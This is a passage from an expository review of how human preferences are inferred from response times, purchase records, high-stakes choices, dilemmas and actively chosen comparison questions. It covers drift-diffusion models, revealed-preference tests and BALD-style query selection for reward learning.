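*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* describes a simple way to use response times. The method codes each choice as 1 or −1. In the drift-diffusion model, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals the utility gap divided by the barrier. For a gap of 2 and a barrier of 1, this ratio is 0.964 / 0.482 = 2. Once the ratio is calculated for many questions, the weights can be estimated with ordinary linear regression.

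In simulations based on three real-world datasets, a learner that used both choices and response times identified the best option more reliably than one that used only choices, given the same total time. The benefit came mainly from questions where people had strong preferences. When preferences were weak, response times added little but did not make the results worse.

The method needs several answers to each question, whereas an annotator usually answers a comparison once. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, developed a version for data of that kind. They first estimate t, the expected decision time for each question. The obvious next step would be to find the gap r that minimizes

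(Y − r·t)²

where Y is the choice, coded as before. But if t is 10 percent too high, r will be about 9 percent too low. Sawarni and colleagues therefore minimize

(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²

where T is the observed decision time and r₀ is a rough first estimate of the gap, for example from choices alone. The added term almost cancels the error in t. If t is 10 percent too high and r₀ is 10 percent too low, r will be less than 1 percent off.

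They prove that, for a reward that is a weighted sum, the variance of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the weights, but only linearly when response times are included. Their method also outperformed the standard one in experiments, including one on preferences between images. These experiments used synthetic or partly synthetic data, so they don't show how well the method would work when real people depart from the drift-diffusion model.

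*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes less about how decisions work, requiring only that faster answers tend to indicate stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons. Suppose one annotator answers two comparisons in 4 and 8 seconds, and a slower annotator answers two others in 10 and 20. Ranking all four together by speed would treat the first annotator's weaker preference (8 seconds) as stronger than the second annotator's stronger one (10 seconds). ResponseRank instead ranks each annotator's answers separately and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps between the two options in comparisons that were answered faster. It treats comparisons with no recorded time as ordinary training would.

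In tests on synthetic data with simulated response times, ResponseRank predicted choices as accurately as the standard method while using 61 to 83 percent as many comparisons. The advantage disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, so it came from the timing. In their test on language models, they measured preference strength by how much annotators agreed with one another, not by response times. None of these three papers reports training a language model on how long real annotators took to decide.

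### Other reasons for a slow answer

A single slow answer is weak evidence that a choice was close, because people's response times are noisy. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, people took on average only one or two seconds longer on the controversial pairs than on the easy ones, but individual response times had a standard deviation of around nine seconds.

Reading time is a particular problem in language tasks. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat it as constant for images, but that it may vary with the text. An annotator may need a minute to read two long responses and only a second or two to choose between them, in which case the total time mostly reflects length. Grouping comparisons by length, as ResponseRank allows, would help. Distraction is easier to deal with. An annotator who answers the phone mid-question may seem to have taken ten minutes to decide,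 but a ranking treats this only as the slowest answer in its group.

Differences between people can be just as misleading. In the drift-diffusion model, a cautious person with a barrier of 2 and a utility gap of 2 takes about as long as someone with a barrier of 1 who has no preference at all. But the cautious person will choose the same option 99.97 percent of the time, while the other will choose each option half the time. Comparing each person only with themselves avoids this mistake if their caution stays constant during the experiment.

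The hardest problem is that people may be slow because a trade-off is difficult, even when their preference is strong. Shubatt and Yang found that people took longer when the ratio was low, even after controlling for the utility gap. Someone using a method based on the drift-diffusion model would interpret these slow answers as weak preferences. If response times depended only on this ratio, people would take equally long over every choice without a trade-off, because the ratio for such choices is always 1. A person comparing three hours with $60,000 would then decide equally quickly whatever an hour was worth to them, so their response time would reveal nothing.

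## Field evidence: everyday purchases and rare high-stakes choices

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote the questions. Outside the laboratory, people make thousands of small purchases and a few life-changing decisions. These choices have real consequences, but an observer can study only the ones people happened to face.

### Why purchases rarely contradict one another

Economists can test whether a shopper has consistent preferences by checking the purchase record for the contradictory cycles in Afriat's result. But passing the test is weak evidence of consistency if almost any set of purchases would have passed.

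In an example adapted from Dean and Martin's *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data* (2011), a shopper spends $10 a week on coffee and tea. In the first week both cost $2 a packet, and the shopper buys one coffee and four teas. In the second week coffee costs $3 and tea $1, and the shopper buys three coffees and one tea. The second basket would have cost only $8 in the first week, so the shopper seems to prefer the first basket. But the first basket would have cost only $7 in the second week, so that week's choice suggests the opposite preference.

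Most pairs of purchases would not produce this contradiction. If packets can be divided, the two budgets cross at 2.5 packets of each drink, which cost $10 in either week. To fail the test, the shopper has to buy less than 2.5 packets of coffee in the first week and more than 2.5 in the second. They can afford at most 5 packets of coffee in the first week and 3.33 in the second. Someone who picked a point on each budget at random would meet the first condition half the time and the second a quarter of the time, so they would fail the test only 12.5 percent of the time.

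If the shopper had $15 or more in the second week, they could afford every basket that was available in the first, so no purchases could contradict each other. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, report that tests on annual data may be weak for this reason, as incomes grow over time while relative prices stay fairly stable. Echenique, Lee and Shum use supermarket records partly because prices there change more often relative to spending.

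A shopper whose purchases pass a consistency test may still have revealed little about their tastes. Crawford and De Rock (2013) explain in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that purchases limit what a shopper's preferences could be, but after only a few purchases these limits can be so loose that very different preferences fit. The limits tighten as the observer sees more purchases at different prices.

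### How often random shoppers pass

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, introduced what is still the most common way to measure how demanding a test is. The researcher simulates people choosing at random from the real budgets and counts how many fail. Beatty and Crawford (2010), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, worried that a high pass rate may only mean "almost anything goes". They score a test by taking the share of real people who pass and subtracting the share of all possible behavior that would pass. In a panel of Spanish households, this adjustment radically changed their view of how well the theory performed.

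The table shows this score for two laboratory experiments that Andreoni and colleagues describe and for the grocery purchases of 977 Denver households, which Dean and Martin tracked for 24 months.

| Choices | Random choosers who pass | Real people who pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing money with another person | 25% | 91% | 66 points |
| Trading the size of a prize against the chance of winning it | 9% | 56% | 47 points |
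| Monthly spending on drinks, meals and snacks | about 10% | 31% | about 21 points |

The grocery test was demanding enough for its results to be informative about the households. Most households contradicted themselves, but only slightly. To remove the contradictions, Dean and Martin had to disregard evidence worth 0.16 percent of the average household's spending. The figure for random choosers was 0.45 percent, so real households were more consistent, though not by a wide margin.

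These measures also depend on where people tend to choose. Andreoni and colleagues created imaginary people by combining one person's choice from the first budget with another person's choice from the second. In one example, Bronars' method gives a failure rate of about 12 percent. The imaginary people fail 25 percent of the time if the real choices lie close to where the budgets cross, and never if they lie far away. A budget therefore tests someone best if it crosses another near the point they would choose. Similarly, a question about a pay cut is most useful when the cut is close to the largest one the person would accept.

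The test becomes much weaker as the number of goods increases. When Dean and Martin divided the same groceries into 38 categories instead of three, random choosers almost never failed. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) proves that the share of possible behavior that fails the test shrinks exponentially as goods are added. In its simulations, with prices that vary as much as in real grocery data, 99.96 percent of possible behavior passes when a shopper makes ten purchases from 24 goods.

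The reason is that every contradiction includes a basket that the shopper could also have afforded when prices were higher on average. That is possible only if the shopper spent heavily on goods that were relatively cheap at those other prices. With many goods, most possible baskets spread spending too evenly to meet this condition. Collecting more data helps only slowly, especially when there are many goods. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) calculates how many purchases are enough to detect a departure from consistent preferences. If we ignore logarithmic factors, a departure half as large requires about 32 times as many purchases with two goods, and about 8,000 times as many with ten.

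Stronger assumptions about preferences help more. When Crawford and Tian's test assumes that shoppers have separate preferences within six groups of four related goods, at most about 7 percent of possible behavior passes. A shopper who fails may still have consistent preferences that don't fit those groups. The weighted sum in the logistic model is an even stronger assumption, so an observer who uses it can learn something from almost every trade-off.

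Purchases can also reveal how people differ. Dean and Martin took 30 employed single people under 40 and treated all their purchases as if one person had made them. To make the combined purchases consistent, they had to disregard evidence worth almost 12 percent of spending, compared with about 0.11 percent when they treated the 30 people separately. The figure for random choosers pooled in the same way was only about 8 percent. The 30 people clearly did not share the same tastes, though most were individually close to consistent.

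Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* that people who were more consistent in the supermarket were no more consistent when they made risky choices in an experiment. This casts doubt on whether an observer could measure how noisy someone's choices are from their groceries and use the result to interpret their larger decisions. Groceries also differ mainly in price, taste and convenience, so even perfectly consistent shopping reveals little about how a person weighs honesty or family.

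### Larger stakes in games

Game shows offer a rare chance to observe simple decisions about large sums. In *Deal or No Deal*, a contestant owns one of a set of closed boxes that contain different prizes, and opens the others a few at a time to learn which prizes their own box does not contain. After each round, a "banker" offers to buy the contestant's box, and the contestant either takes the money or plays on.

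Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) studied contestants on the game show *Deal or No Deal* and found that earlier luck explained a large part of their choices. Contestants took more risks after unexpectedly bad or unexpectedly good results. A Dutch contestant named Frank had lost most of the large prizes and had only €10 and €10,000 left. The banker offered him €6,000, more than the average of the two. Frank refused and went home with €10. Someone who saw only that decision would conclude that Frank enjoyed risk, but he may have been trying to win back what he felt he had lost.

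The size of the prizes mattered less. Post and colleagues had students play the same game for much smaller amounts, and the students made choices similar to the contestants'. Multiplying the students' prizes by ten also made little difference. Contestants seemed to judge an offer against what they had come to expect, so higher stakes did not much change their choices or their consistency.

Contestants also differed from one another. An earlier version of the paper *Deal or No Deal*, based on 53 Australian and Dutch episodes, estimated an average relative risk aversion of roughly 1 to 2. Someone with €50,000 in savings and an even chance of winning €100,000 or nothing would accept about €37,000 instead of gambling if their risk aversion were 1, and €25,000 if it were 2. Some contestants preferred to gamble even when the banker's offer was fair.

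Stakes had a much larger effect in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Refusing a low offer reveals how much someone will sacrifice to avoid rewarding unfair treatment. Early experiments found little difference between stakes of $10 and $100. *Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (List, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in India with a much wider range of sums, from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and a design that encouraged low offers. People were less likely to refuse the same percentage of a larger sum, and refusals approached zero as the stakes rose.

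These people's values need not have changed. Someone who would pay 50 rupees to punish an unfair split would refuse a fifth of 20 rupees (4 rupees) but accept a fifth of 20,000 (4,000 rupees). At the highest stakes, nearly everyone accepts, so an observer can no longer tell who cares more about fairness. The money grew, but the insult of an unfair offer may not have. High stakes make a choice more informative only if both sides of the trade-off grow together, as the extra pay and the extra distance do in the job example.

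*Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies of how much people offer. Larger stakes had almost no effect on offers in the ultimatum game. They slightly reduced the share that people gave away in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse and generosity is the only reason to give. Someone who gives 25 percent of $10 and 20 percent of $1,000 gives $2.50 and then $200, so they appear less generous at the higher stake if an observer measures shares, and more generous if the observer measures dollars.

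Higher stakes might still help if they made people more careful. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, such as estimating a probability that depends partly on how common something is. Some students earned nothing for correct answers, some could earn a normal laboratory payment, and some could earn 100 times as much, more than a month's income. The highest pay made students spend 40 percent longer on the problems, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

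The drift-diffusion model suggests why more effort might not help. Higher pay may raise the barrier, so people gather more evidence before they answer. This reduces random slips, but if someone misunderstands a problem, the evidence drifts toward the wrong answer, and a higher barrier makes that answer more likely. These problems had correct answers, so the study doesn't measure values directly, but it does suggest that an observer should expect systematic mistakes even in important decisions. Response times are also harder to interpret, since people may take longer because a choice matters rather than because the options are close in value.

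### Survival on the Titanic and the Lusitania

*Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms exploring the Titanic and Lusitania disasters* (Frey, Savage and Torgler, 2010) compares two shipwrecks. The Titanic hit an iceberg in 1912 and took two hours and 40 minutes to sink. The Lusitania sank within 18 minutes after a German submarine torpedoed it in 1915. The two ships and their passengers were fairly similar.

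Women, children and first-class passengers were more likely than others to survive the Titanic. On the Lusitania, women and children had no such advantage, and people between 16 and 35, who were probably the fittest, did best. Frey and colleagues propose that the difference was time. When people have only minutes, the impulse to flee dominates, but when a ship sinks slowly, they have time to start following social norms again. If so, the same people might have behaved selfishly on the Lusitania and generously on the Titanic, and the survival figures don't necessarily mean that the men on the Titanic cared more about protecting others.

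But survival was only loosely connected to passengers' choices, because it also depended on where their cabins were, which lifeboats the crew could launch and what the officers ordered. The Lusitania tilted so sharply that many of its boats were unusable. Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, examined 18 shipwrecks involving more than 15,000 people and found no association between how long a disaster lasted and how much social norms affected survival. Women generally fared worse than men, but captains had the power to enforce a different outcome. Survival on the Titanic may therefore reflect its officers' orders more than its passengers' values. Time pressure remains a plausible explanation for the difference between the two ships, but two cases can't establish it.

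### Hypothetical and real dilemmas

Psychologists can present people with a dilemma that seems real without putting anyone in danger. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) did this in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. The title refers to the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Participants stood before two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. A machine would give the five mice a painful electric shock after 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the participants did not know this beforehand.

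In this situation, 84 percent pressed the button. In a separate group who only read about the dilemma, 66 percent said they would press it, so people were about twice as likely to spare the single mouse when the choice was hypothetical. Participants had also answered traditional written dilemmas. Their answers did not predict who would press the real button, but did predict some of what people thought and felt about the decision.

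In *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, Plunkett and Greene (2019) replied that other studies had linked answers to such dilemmas with real behavior, and that the dilemmas are mainly for studying how people think, not for predicting what they will do. A psychologist can learn from a hypothetical case which considerations conflict, even if people weigh them differently in real choices.

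The failure to predict individual choices is also less surprising given that 84 percent of participants pressed the button, which left little variation to predict. Like other strong situations, the real dilemma may have masked differences between people that showed up in the written dilemmas. Each person made the real choice only once, and a single answer to a dilemma is often unstable. Some participants may also have suspected that a university would not really shock mice, which would have made their choice closer to a hypothetical one.

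The 18-point gap is harder to explain away, and it matters for measuring how much weight people give a consideration. An observer who relied on the written version would overestimate people's reluctance to harm one animal to spare five, no matter how many people they asked.

### Major decisions settled by a coin toss

In theory, the most informative decision is an important one that the person finds almost impossible to make. For *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) found many people in this position by setting up a website where they could toss a virtual coin to help them decide. Visitors tossed it more than 20,000 times for decisions such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship. Levitt asked them two and six months later what they had done and how happy they were.

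People who made an important change were happier than those who did not, but this alone proves little, since people may make changes when their lives are already improving. The coin toss avoids this problem because it divided people at random. Those assigned to make a change were much more likely to do so, and after six months they were happier on average than those assigned to carry on as before.

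If these people had been undecided because both options were equally good for them, the coin should have made no difference on average. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing decisions. They seem to become undecided only once change is clearly better.

Such a bias would distort the weights that an observer infers from close calls. Suppose the person in the earlier examples, who values an hour at $20,000, also gives their current job a $10,000 bonus simply because it is familiar. If they hold the distant job, they will be undecided about one that is three hours closer when it pays $50,000 less, and an observer will conclude that they value an hour at about $16,700. If they hold the closer job, they will be undecided about the distant one when it pays $70,000 more, which implies about $23,300. An observer who sees people considering moves in both directions can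 average the two estimates and recover the $20,000, provided that the bias is equally strong each way.

This interpretation treats happiness as the measure of a good decision. Someone who stays in an unhappy marriage for the sake of their children may be acting on their values, even if leaving would have made them happier. The study also relies on people who went to a website to toss a coin, answered later surveys and reported their own happiness. The coin toss can show the effect of a change only for people who were willing to let it influence them. These people may have been unusually undecided, which makes them ideal for studying close decisions but limits what the results show about everyone else.

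### Few choices by unusual people

If noise stays constant as stakes rise, an observer needs about 11 dilemmas to estimate the value of an hour to within $2,000. Few people ever face 11 such decisions about their careers, and those who do may change their priorities meanwhile. Researchers therefore combine decisions from many people, but a single set of preferences can fit a group badly even when its members have similar recorded characteristics, as with Dean and Martin's 30 shoppers.

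People also don't face rare decisions at random. Game-show contestants apply, and producers choose among them. Only people who have moved away from their parents have to decide whether to move back. Suppose half of all people are rooted and half are mobile, and 10 percent of the rooted and 40 percent of the mobile move away for work. Everyone who left is later offered a job near their parents at a third less pay. If 90 percent of rooted people and 30 percent of mobile people would accept, then 42 percent of those who get the offer will take it, compared with 60 percent if the whole population got it.

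An observer can correct for this only by modeling how people came to face the decision. The earlier move is also informative, because anyone who left has shown some willingness to live far from their parents. But estimating how much it reveals requires data on the people who stayed, and studies of rare decisions often leave them out.

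## Simulations: letting the learner pick the questions

A learner that asks its own questions can pick the ones most likely to teach it something, which someone studying real decisions can't do. This is called active query selection. Most tests of it are simulations, in which a program with known weights stands in for the person. Researchers can then compare the learner's estimate with the true weights, which they can't do with a real person. But the program makes only the kinds of mistakes its designers built in.

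### Scoring the possible questions

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, use a typical version of the procedure:

1. The learner keeps a collection of plausible weights, in this case 200 sets of them.
2. It draws 50 questions at random and scores each one by how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty.
3. It asks the question with the highest score.
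4. It applies Bayes' rule, so that weights that predicted the answer become more plausible and the others less so. It then draws a new collection and returns to step 2.

After the last question, the learner's estimate is the average of the collection.

Methods differ mainly in how they score questions. Suppose a learner is estimating how much pay someone would give up for an hour less travel, and it assigns a 25% chance to each of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000. The person's choices again follow the logistic model, and $10,000 of pay adds one point of utility. The table compares four questions about two jobs.

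| The first job is… | The second job pays… | Average chance of taking the first | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same distance away | the same | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| half an hour closer | $12,500 more | 50% | 50% | 0.05 bits |
| three hours closer | $75,000 more | 50% | 50% | 0.61 bits |
| three hours closer | the same | 99% | 2% | 0.02 bits |

Volume removal measures how much plausibility the four values will lose on average when the person answers. Each value keeps a fraction of its plausibility equal to the probability it gave the person's answer. If the person takes a job three hours closer instead of $75,000, the $10,000 value keeps 1 percent and the $40,000 value keeps 99 percent. On average across the two possible answers, the four values together lose half their plausibility.

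The question about two identical jobs scores just as well. The person has no reason to prefer either job, so under each of the four values, both answers have a probability of 50 percent. Whichever answer the person gives, each value loses half its plausibility. Because all four lose the same share, the learner learns nothing. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* that a question with identical options always gets the highest possible score under volume removal.

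Expected information gain avoids this mistake by subtracting the unpredictability that comes from noise:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the weights were known

The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Before asking about three hours and $75,000, the learner has one bit of uncertainty about the answer. Given the value of an hour to the person, 0.39 bits would remain on average, because people sometimes make mistakes. The expected gain is therefore 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 bits. With identical jobs, the value of an hour would not help predict the answer, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If people never made mistakes, the second term would be zero for any question about a real difference, and the learner could ask whichever of these questions had the most unpredictable answer.

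Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, calculates information gain in this way. It gives higher scores to questions for which plausible weights confidently predict different answers. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011), BALD clearly outperformed randomly chosen questions, although the preferences tested came from numerical datasets rather than people's choices.

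If the person takes the closer job in the $75,000 question, the learner should assign a combined 90 percent probability to $30,000 and $40,000. The next question should distinguish between those two values. Asking about three hours against $105,000 would provide 0.37 bits of information, compared with 0.25 for repeating the first question.

This helps explain why an informative question can still be easy to answer. The $75,000 question is a close call only on average. Someone who values an hour at $10,000 would turn down the closer job 99 percent of the time, and someone who values it at $40,000 would take it just as reliably. The best questions become close calls for the person answering only as the learner narrows the range.

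A reward model has too many parameters for a learner to track every plausible combination, so researchers often train several copies and measure the model's uncertainty by how much they disagree. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) considers both information gain and a simpler score, p(1 − p), where p is the share of copies that predict a win for the first option. The same expression appears in the formula for Fisher information, but there p is the chance that the person chooses the first option. If the four values in the example were four copies, they would split two against two on both the half-hour question and the $75,000 question. The simpler score would then give both questions its maximum of 0.25, even though one gives almost 12 times as much information as the other.

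### Early work with robots

Collecting data from people who work with physical robots is slow and expensive, so robotics researchers had good reason to choose their questions carefully. In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal to learn what people wanted a robot to do. They showed that always picking the best next question performs within a guaranteed bound of the best possible sequence. Bıyık and colleagues point out that this guarantee applies to the volume removed, which is a poor measure of how much the robot has learned.

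Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is learning how fast to merge and considers every speed from 20 to 30 mph equally likely. If the person answering never made mistakes, the car could halve the range by asking whether they prefer 24.9 or 25.1 mph. But hardly anyone could tell the difference. Asking about 21 or 29 mph would divide the range at the same point, and most people would have a clear answer.

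In simulations of four robot tasks, information gain recovered the weights faster than volume removal did. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes, especially on the early questions. Bıyık and colleagues also tested both methods on real people, 15 with two simulated robots and 12 with a physical robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each method, without knowing which was which. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behavior the robot learned from them. This is good evidence that a learner should consider how well people can answer its questions, although the groups were small and the tasks had only a few considerations.

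A robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. If each question has a drawback, such as taking up the person's time, the robot should stop once the drawback of even the best question outweighs its value.

Demonstrations can further reduce the number of questions needed. In simulations of three tasks, a robot that saw one demonstration and then asked 10 questions did as well as one that asked 20 to 35 questions without a demonstration. But in the robot-arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three demonstrations led to worse results than one. Ghosal and colleagues warn that a robot that overestimates how precisely people demonstrate will rely on demonstrations when it should ask for comparisons. A wrong estimate of noise leads the robot both to ask the wrong questions and to misinterpret the answers.

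In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) selected questions by model uncertainty. They had several copies of a reward model predict which of two short clips of behavior a person would prefer, then asked people about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. In some tasks this made performance worse. They call the method a crude approximation and say that questions should ideally be chosen by the expected value of the information. The method may have failed in those tasks because the copies disagreed about behavior that had little to do with succeeding. Later researchers have faced the same problem when selecting comparisons for language models.

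### The moments that decide a comparison

Someone who compares two clips of a robot may base their answer on a few seconds of each. Information can therefore be concentrated in a few moments of one comparison, as well as in a few comparisons out of many. *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning* (Zhang and Kashima, 2023) presents a reward model designed to find these moments.

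Their model scores each moment of a clip for importance and for how good it looks, multiplies the two scores, and adds up the products over the whole clip. Training rewards the model for predicting preferences correctly and penalizes it in two ways. One penalty pushes the importance of every moment toward zero, so only moments that help predict preferences keep a high value. The other discourages sudden changes in importance, since a decisive event usually lasts several moments.

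Zhang and Kashima tested the method on nine Atari games and four simulated walking or running robots. In *BeamRider*, where the player shoots at enemy spacecraft, they looked at the moment the model rated most important in each of 60 clips. About three-quarters of these moments seemed to matter, and the most common was the loss of the player's ship. The rest showed empty space or a flickering screen. The screen also flickers when a ship explodes, so the model had probably learned to associate the two.

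They also removed the moments with the highest importance from recordings of expert robots and trained new robots to imitate what was left. In three of the four robot tasks, removing 10 percent of the data this way significantly reduced performance, while removing 40 percent at random made no difference.

This suggests that a small share of moments matters a great deal for completing the task. It is weaker evidence that people's preferences depend on only a few moments, because Zhang and Kashima assumed this and their penalties push the model toward that answer whether or not it is true. The preferences were also simulated from the tasks' own scoring rules. On four of the 17 datasets, their method did noticeably worse than an ordinary reward model. They suggest this may happen when many moments contribute to the score.

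### When choosers break the learner's assumptions

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani and colleagues studied what happens if the person does not behave as the learner expects. Their simulated people weighed 3 to 15 considerations and answered up to 50 questions. After each session, the researchers checked how many of 1,000 new choices the learner could predict.

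The simulations compared random questions with two active methods. One was BALD. The other, which we can call the nearest-tie method, asked about the pair closest to a tie under the learner's current estimate. Each result is an average over 50 simulated people.

| What the simulated person does | Active selection compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Changes preferences once, with 5 considerations | BALD often regains the lead, in some cases within 10 to 20 questions |
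| Changes preferences after 20 or 30 questions, with 10 considerations | Often no better, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the session |
| Follows if-then rules instead of adding up considerations | Similar or worse with few considerations; BALD slightly better with many |
| Lets the weight of one consideration depend on another | Better if this happens rarely; otherwise the advantage shrinks |
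| Uses information that the learner lacks | The advantage shrinks as more information is missing |
| Has fixed weights but makes random errors when comparing the totals | BALD is better even with large errors; the nearest-tie method only with small ones |
| Has weights that vary from question to question | Similar, unless the variation is very small |

Both active methods did better than random questions until the person's preferences changed. After that, the learner kept choosing questions to refine weights the person no longer had. Random questions are less efficient, but they don't depend on earlier answers being right. A small change, such as beginning to consider only the most important feature, was easier to follow than a switch to an entirely new set of weights.

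Keswani and colleagues modeled several such changes on psychological research. People may simplify their choices to save effort, or notice new considerations as they go along. Giving recent answers more weight would help, but researchers would have to know about the instability in advance, and the learner would get less information from people whose preferences are stable.

The two kinds of noise have very different effects. The nearest-tie method ignores the stakes, so it may choose two patients who are almost identical, and large random errors then make the answer nearly uninformative. BALD can avoid such pairs because it subtracts the expected noise.

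Weights that vary from question to question are a harder problem, perhaps because they create noise that grows with the stakes. Suppose the value someone places on an hour shifts by $5,000 between questions. This changes the comparison by $2,500 when half an hour is at stake, but by $15,000 when three hours are. A learner that models the noise as constant would keep asking high-stakes questions, even though they may be no more informative than close calls with low stakes.

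It is unclear which rows of the table describe real people. The repeated kidney choices were not enough to fully distinguish changing values from careless answers. A person may well show several of these departures at once, but Keswani and colleagues tested them one at a time. Active selection still seems likely to help with a short questionnaire about a familiar topic. For moral questions that people have never considered, it would be sensible to include some random questions and check whether the learner can predict the answers.

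### Learning from undecided answers

Keswani and colleagues' simulated people always had to choose one option. Flanigan and Si studied what a learner could gain by accepting "undecided" as an answer. To find out how often people hesitate, they searched the 20 interviews about kidney patients for signs of indecision. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and in eight, signs appeared in at least two of the three comparisons. Their definition was broad, since it included phrases such as "probably" and "I guess", which people also use when they have mostly decided.

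In Flanigan and Si's model, a person adds up the evidence for each option separately. If both totals are small, the person is indifferent, as most people would be about whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If both totals are large and similar, the person is in conflict, as they might be about saving their mother or 1,000 strangers. The model measures conflict by dividing the difference between the totals by their sum, the same ratio that Shubatt and Yang use.

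An undecided answer can be informative because it puts both a lower and an upper bound on a weight. Suppose that someone is undecided whenever this ratio is below 0.25, and that they can't choose between a job three hours closer and one that pays $60,000 more. If we ignore noise, they must value an hour at between $12,000 and about $33,000. If they had taken the closer job without hesitation, the learner would have only a lower bound of about $33,000.

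#### What forced answers cost

Flanigan and Si first simulated people who had to choose even when undecided. The choices involved five considerations, and the learner assumed that everyone followed the logistic model. When undecided, some of the simulated people tossed a coin, some went by the most important consideration that favored either option, and some chose whichever candidate was most like themselves.

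All three habits distorted the estimated weights. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true weights, which can't exceed 2 because the weights add up to 1. The habits produced errors of 14 to 24 percent of that maximum, while people who followed the logistic model throughout produced almost no error. When people relied on their most important consideration, the learner overestimated its weight by an average of 0.13.

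The decisions based on these weights were much better than the weights themselves. Flanigan and Si had the learner pick the best of five candidates and measured its loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst candidates. The average loss was 0.5 percent for coin tossers, 1.1 percent for people who used their most important consideration, and 2.6 percent for those who favored candidates like themselves. In the worst possible case, the losses were 21, 17 and 39 percent, respectively.

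How much forced answers matter therefore depends on the aim. A company that wants a system to make choices people like on average could probably tolerate errors of this size. Those errors would be too large for someone who wants to know a person's trade-offs, or for a hospital that has to worry about rare but serious mistakes.

#### How much faster the learner becomes

In a second set of simulations, Flanigan and Si compared learners that handled indecision differently. Each learner used BALD to choose 100 questions, and they repeated the test with 40 sets of true weights. The table shows the results for moderate indecision, with the thresholds for indifference and conflict both set to 0.4.

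| How the learner handles indecision | Error in the weights after 100 questions | Average loss from decisions after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Uses undecided answers | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Forces a choice, and people follow the logistic model | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Discards undecided answers | 0.34 | 1.8% |

After about 25 questions, the learner that used undecided answers had an error below 0.05, which was lower than the forced-choice learner's error after 100. People distorting their forced answers can't explain this advantage, because the simulated people in that comparison followed exactly the logistic model that the learner used.

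Discarding undecided answers was the worst option. The questions people can't answer are often those in which their priorities conflict, so the remaining answers give a biased picture. With thresholds of 0.6, the error after 100 questions was 0.62 for the learner that discarded undecided answers and 0.012 for the one that used them.

People would not need to explain why they were undecided, because a learner that received one general "undecided" answer did almost as well as one that could distinguish indifference from conflict. The learner also didn't need to be given the thresholds, since it could estimate them along with the weights. Forced choices did better only when people were undecided about nearly everything.

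All of these choosers were simulated, and the simulation favors undecided answers. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say "undecided" to avoid the effort of choosing. They also note that the benefit may be smaller with random questions, because BALD seeks a useful mix of decisive and undecided answers. The simulated people also switched to "undecided" at an exact threshold, although their other answers were noisy. Real people are unlikely to be so precise, and they use the option for different reasons, as McElfresh and colleagues found when they let people flip a coin. Some advantage may well remain, but the figure of 25 questions is probably optimistic.

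### Priorities that leave no trace in single comparisons

Better questions and more answer options can't help if the question format hides what someone cares about. Flanigan and Si prove that asking about one decision at a time can hide a priority that concerns a whole pattern of decisions.

Suppose Ann and Ben could each benefit from either of two equally useful goods, and an automated rule will decide who gets each one. An egalitarian wants them to get one each, so the first good should go to whoever doesn't get the second. If the learner asks who should get the first good without mentioning the second, the person in Flanigan and Si's model considers both possibilities for who gets the second. These favor Ann and Ben equally strongly, so they cancel out.

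Suppose this person gives equality a weight of 90 percent and helping family 10 percent, and that Ann is a relative. Equality cancels out of both questions, so only the preference for family affects the answers. The person will tend to choose Ann each time, but with many apparent slips. A learner that doesn't know how noisy the person is can't tell this person from someone who cares only about family and answers carelessly. It will conclude that both goods should go to Ann. By the person's own weights, that outcome scores 0.10, while giving one good to each scores 0.95.

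The proof covers any priority that cancels out exactly in this way, and it holds even if the learner asks every possible single-case question an unlimited number of times. Knowing that the person might be egalitarian doesn't help, because every weight on equality below 100 percent fits the answers equally well.

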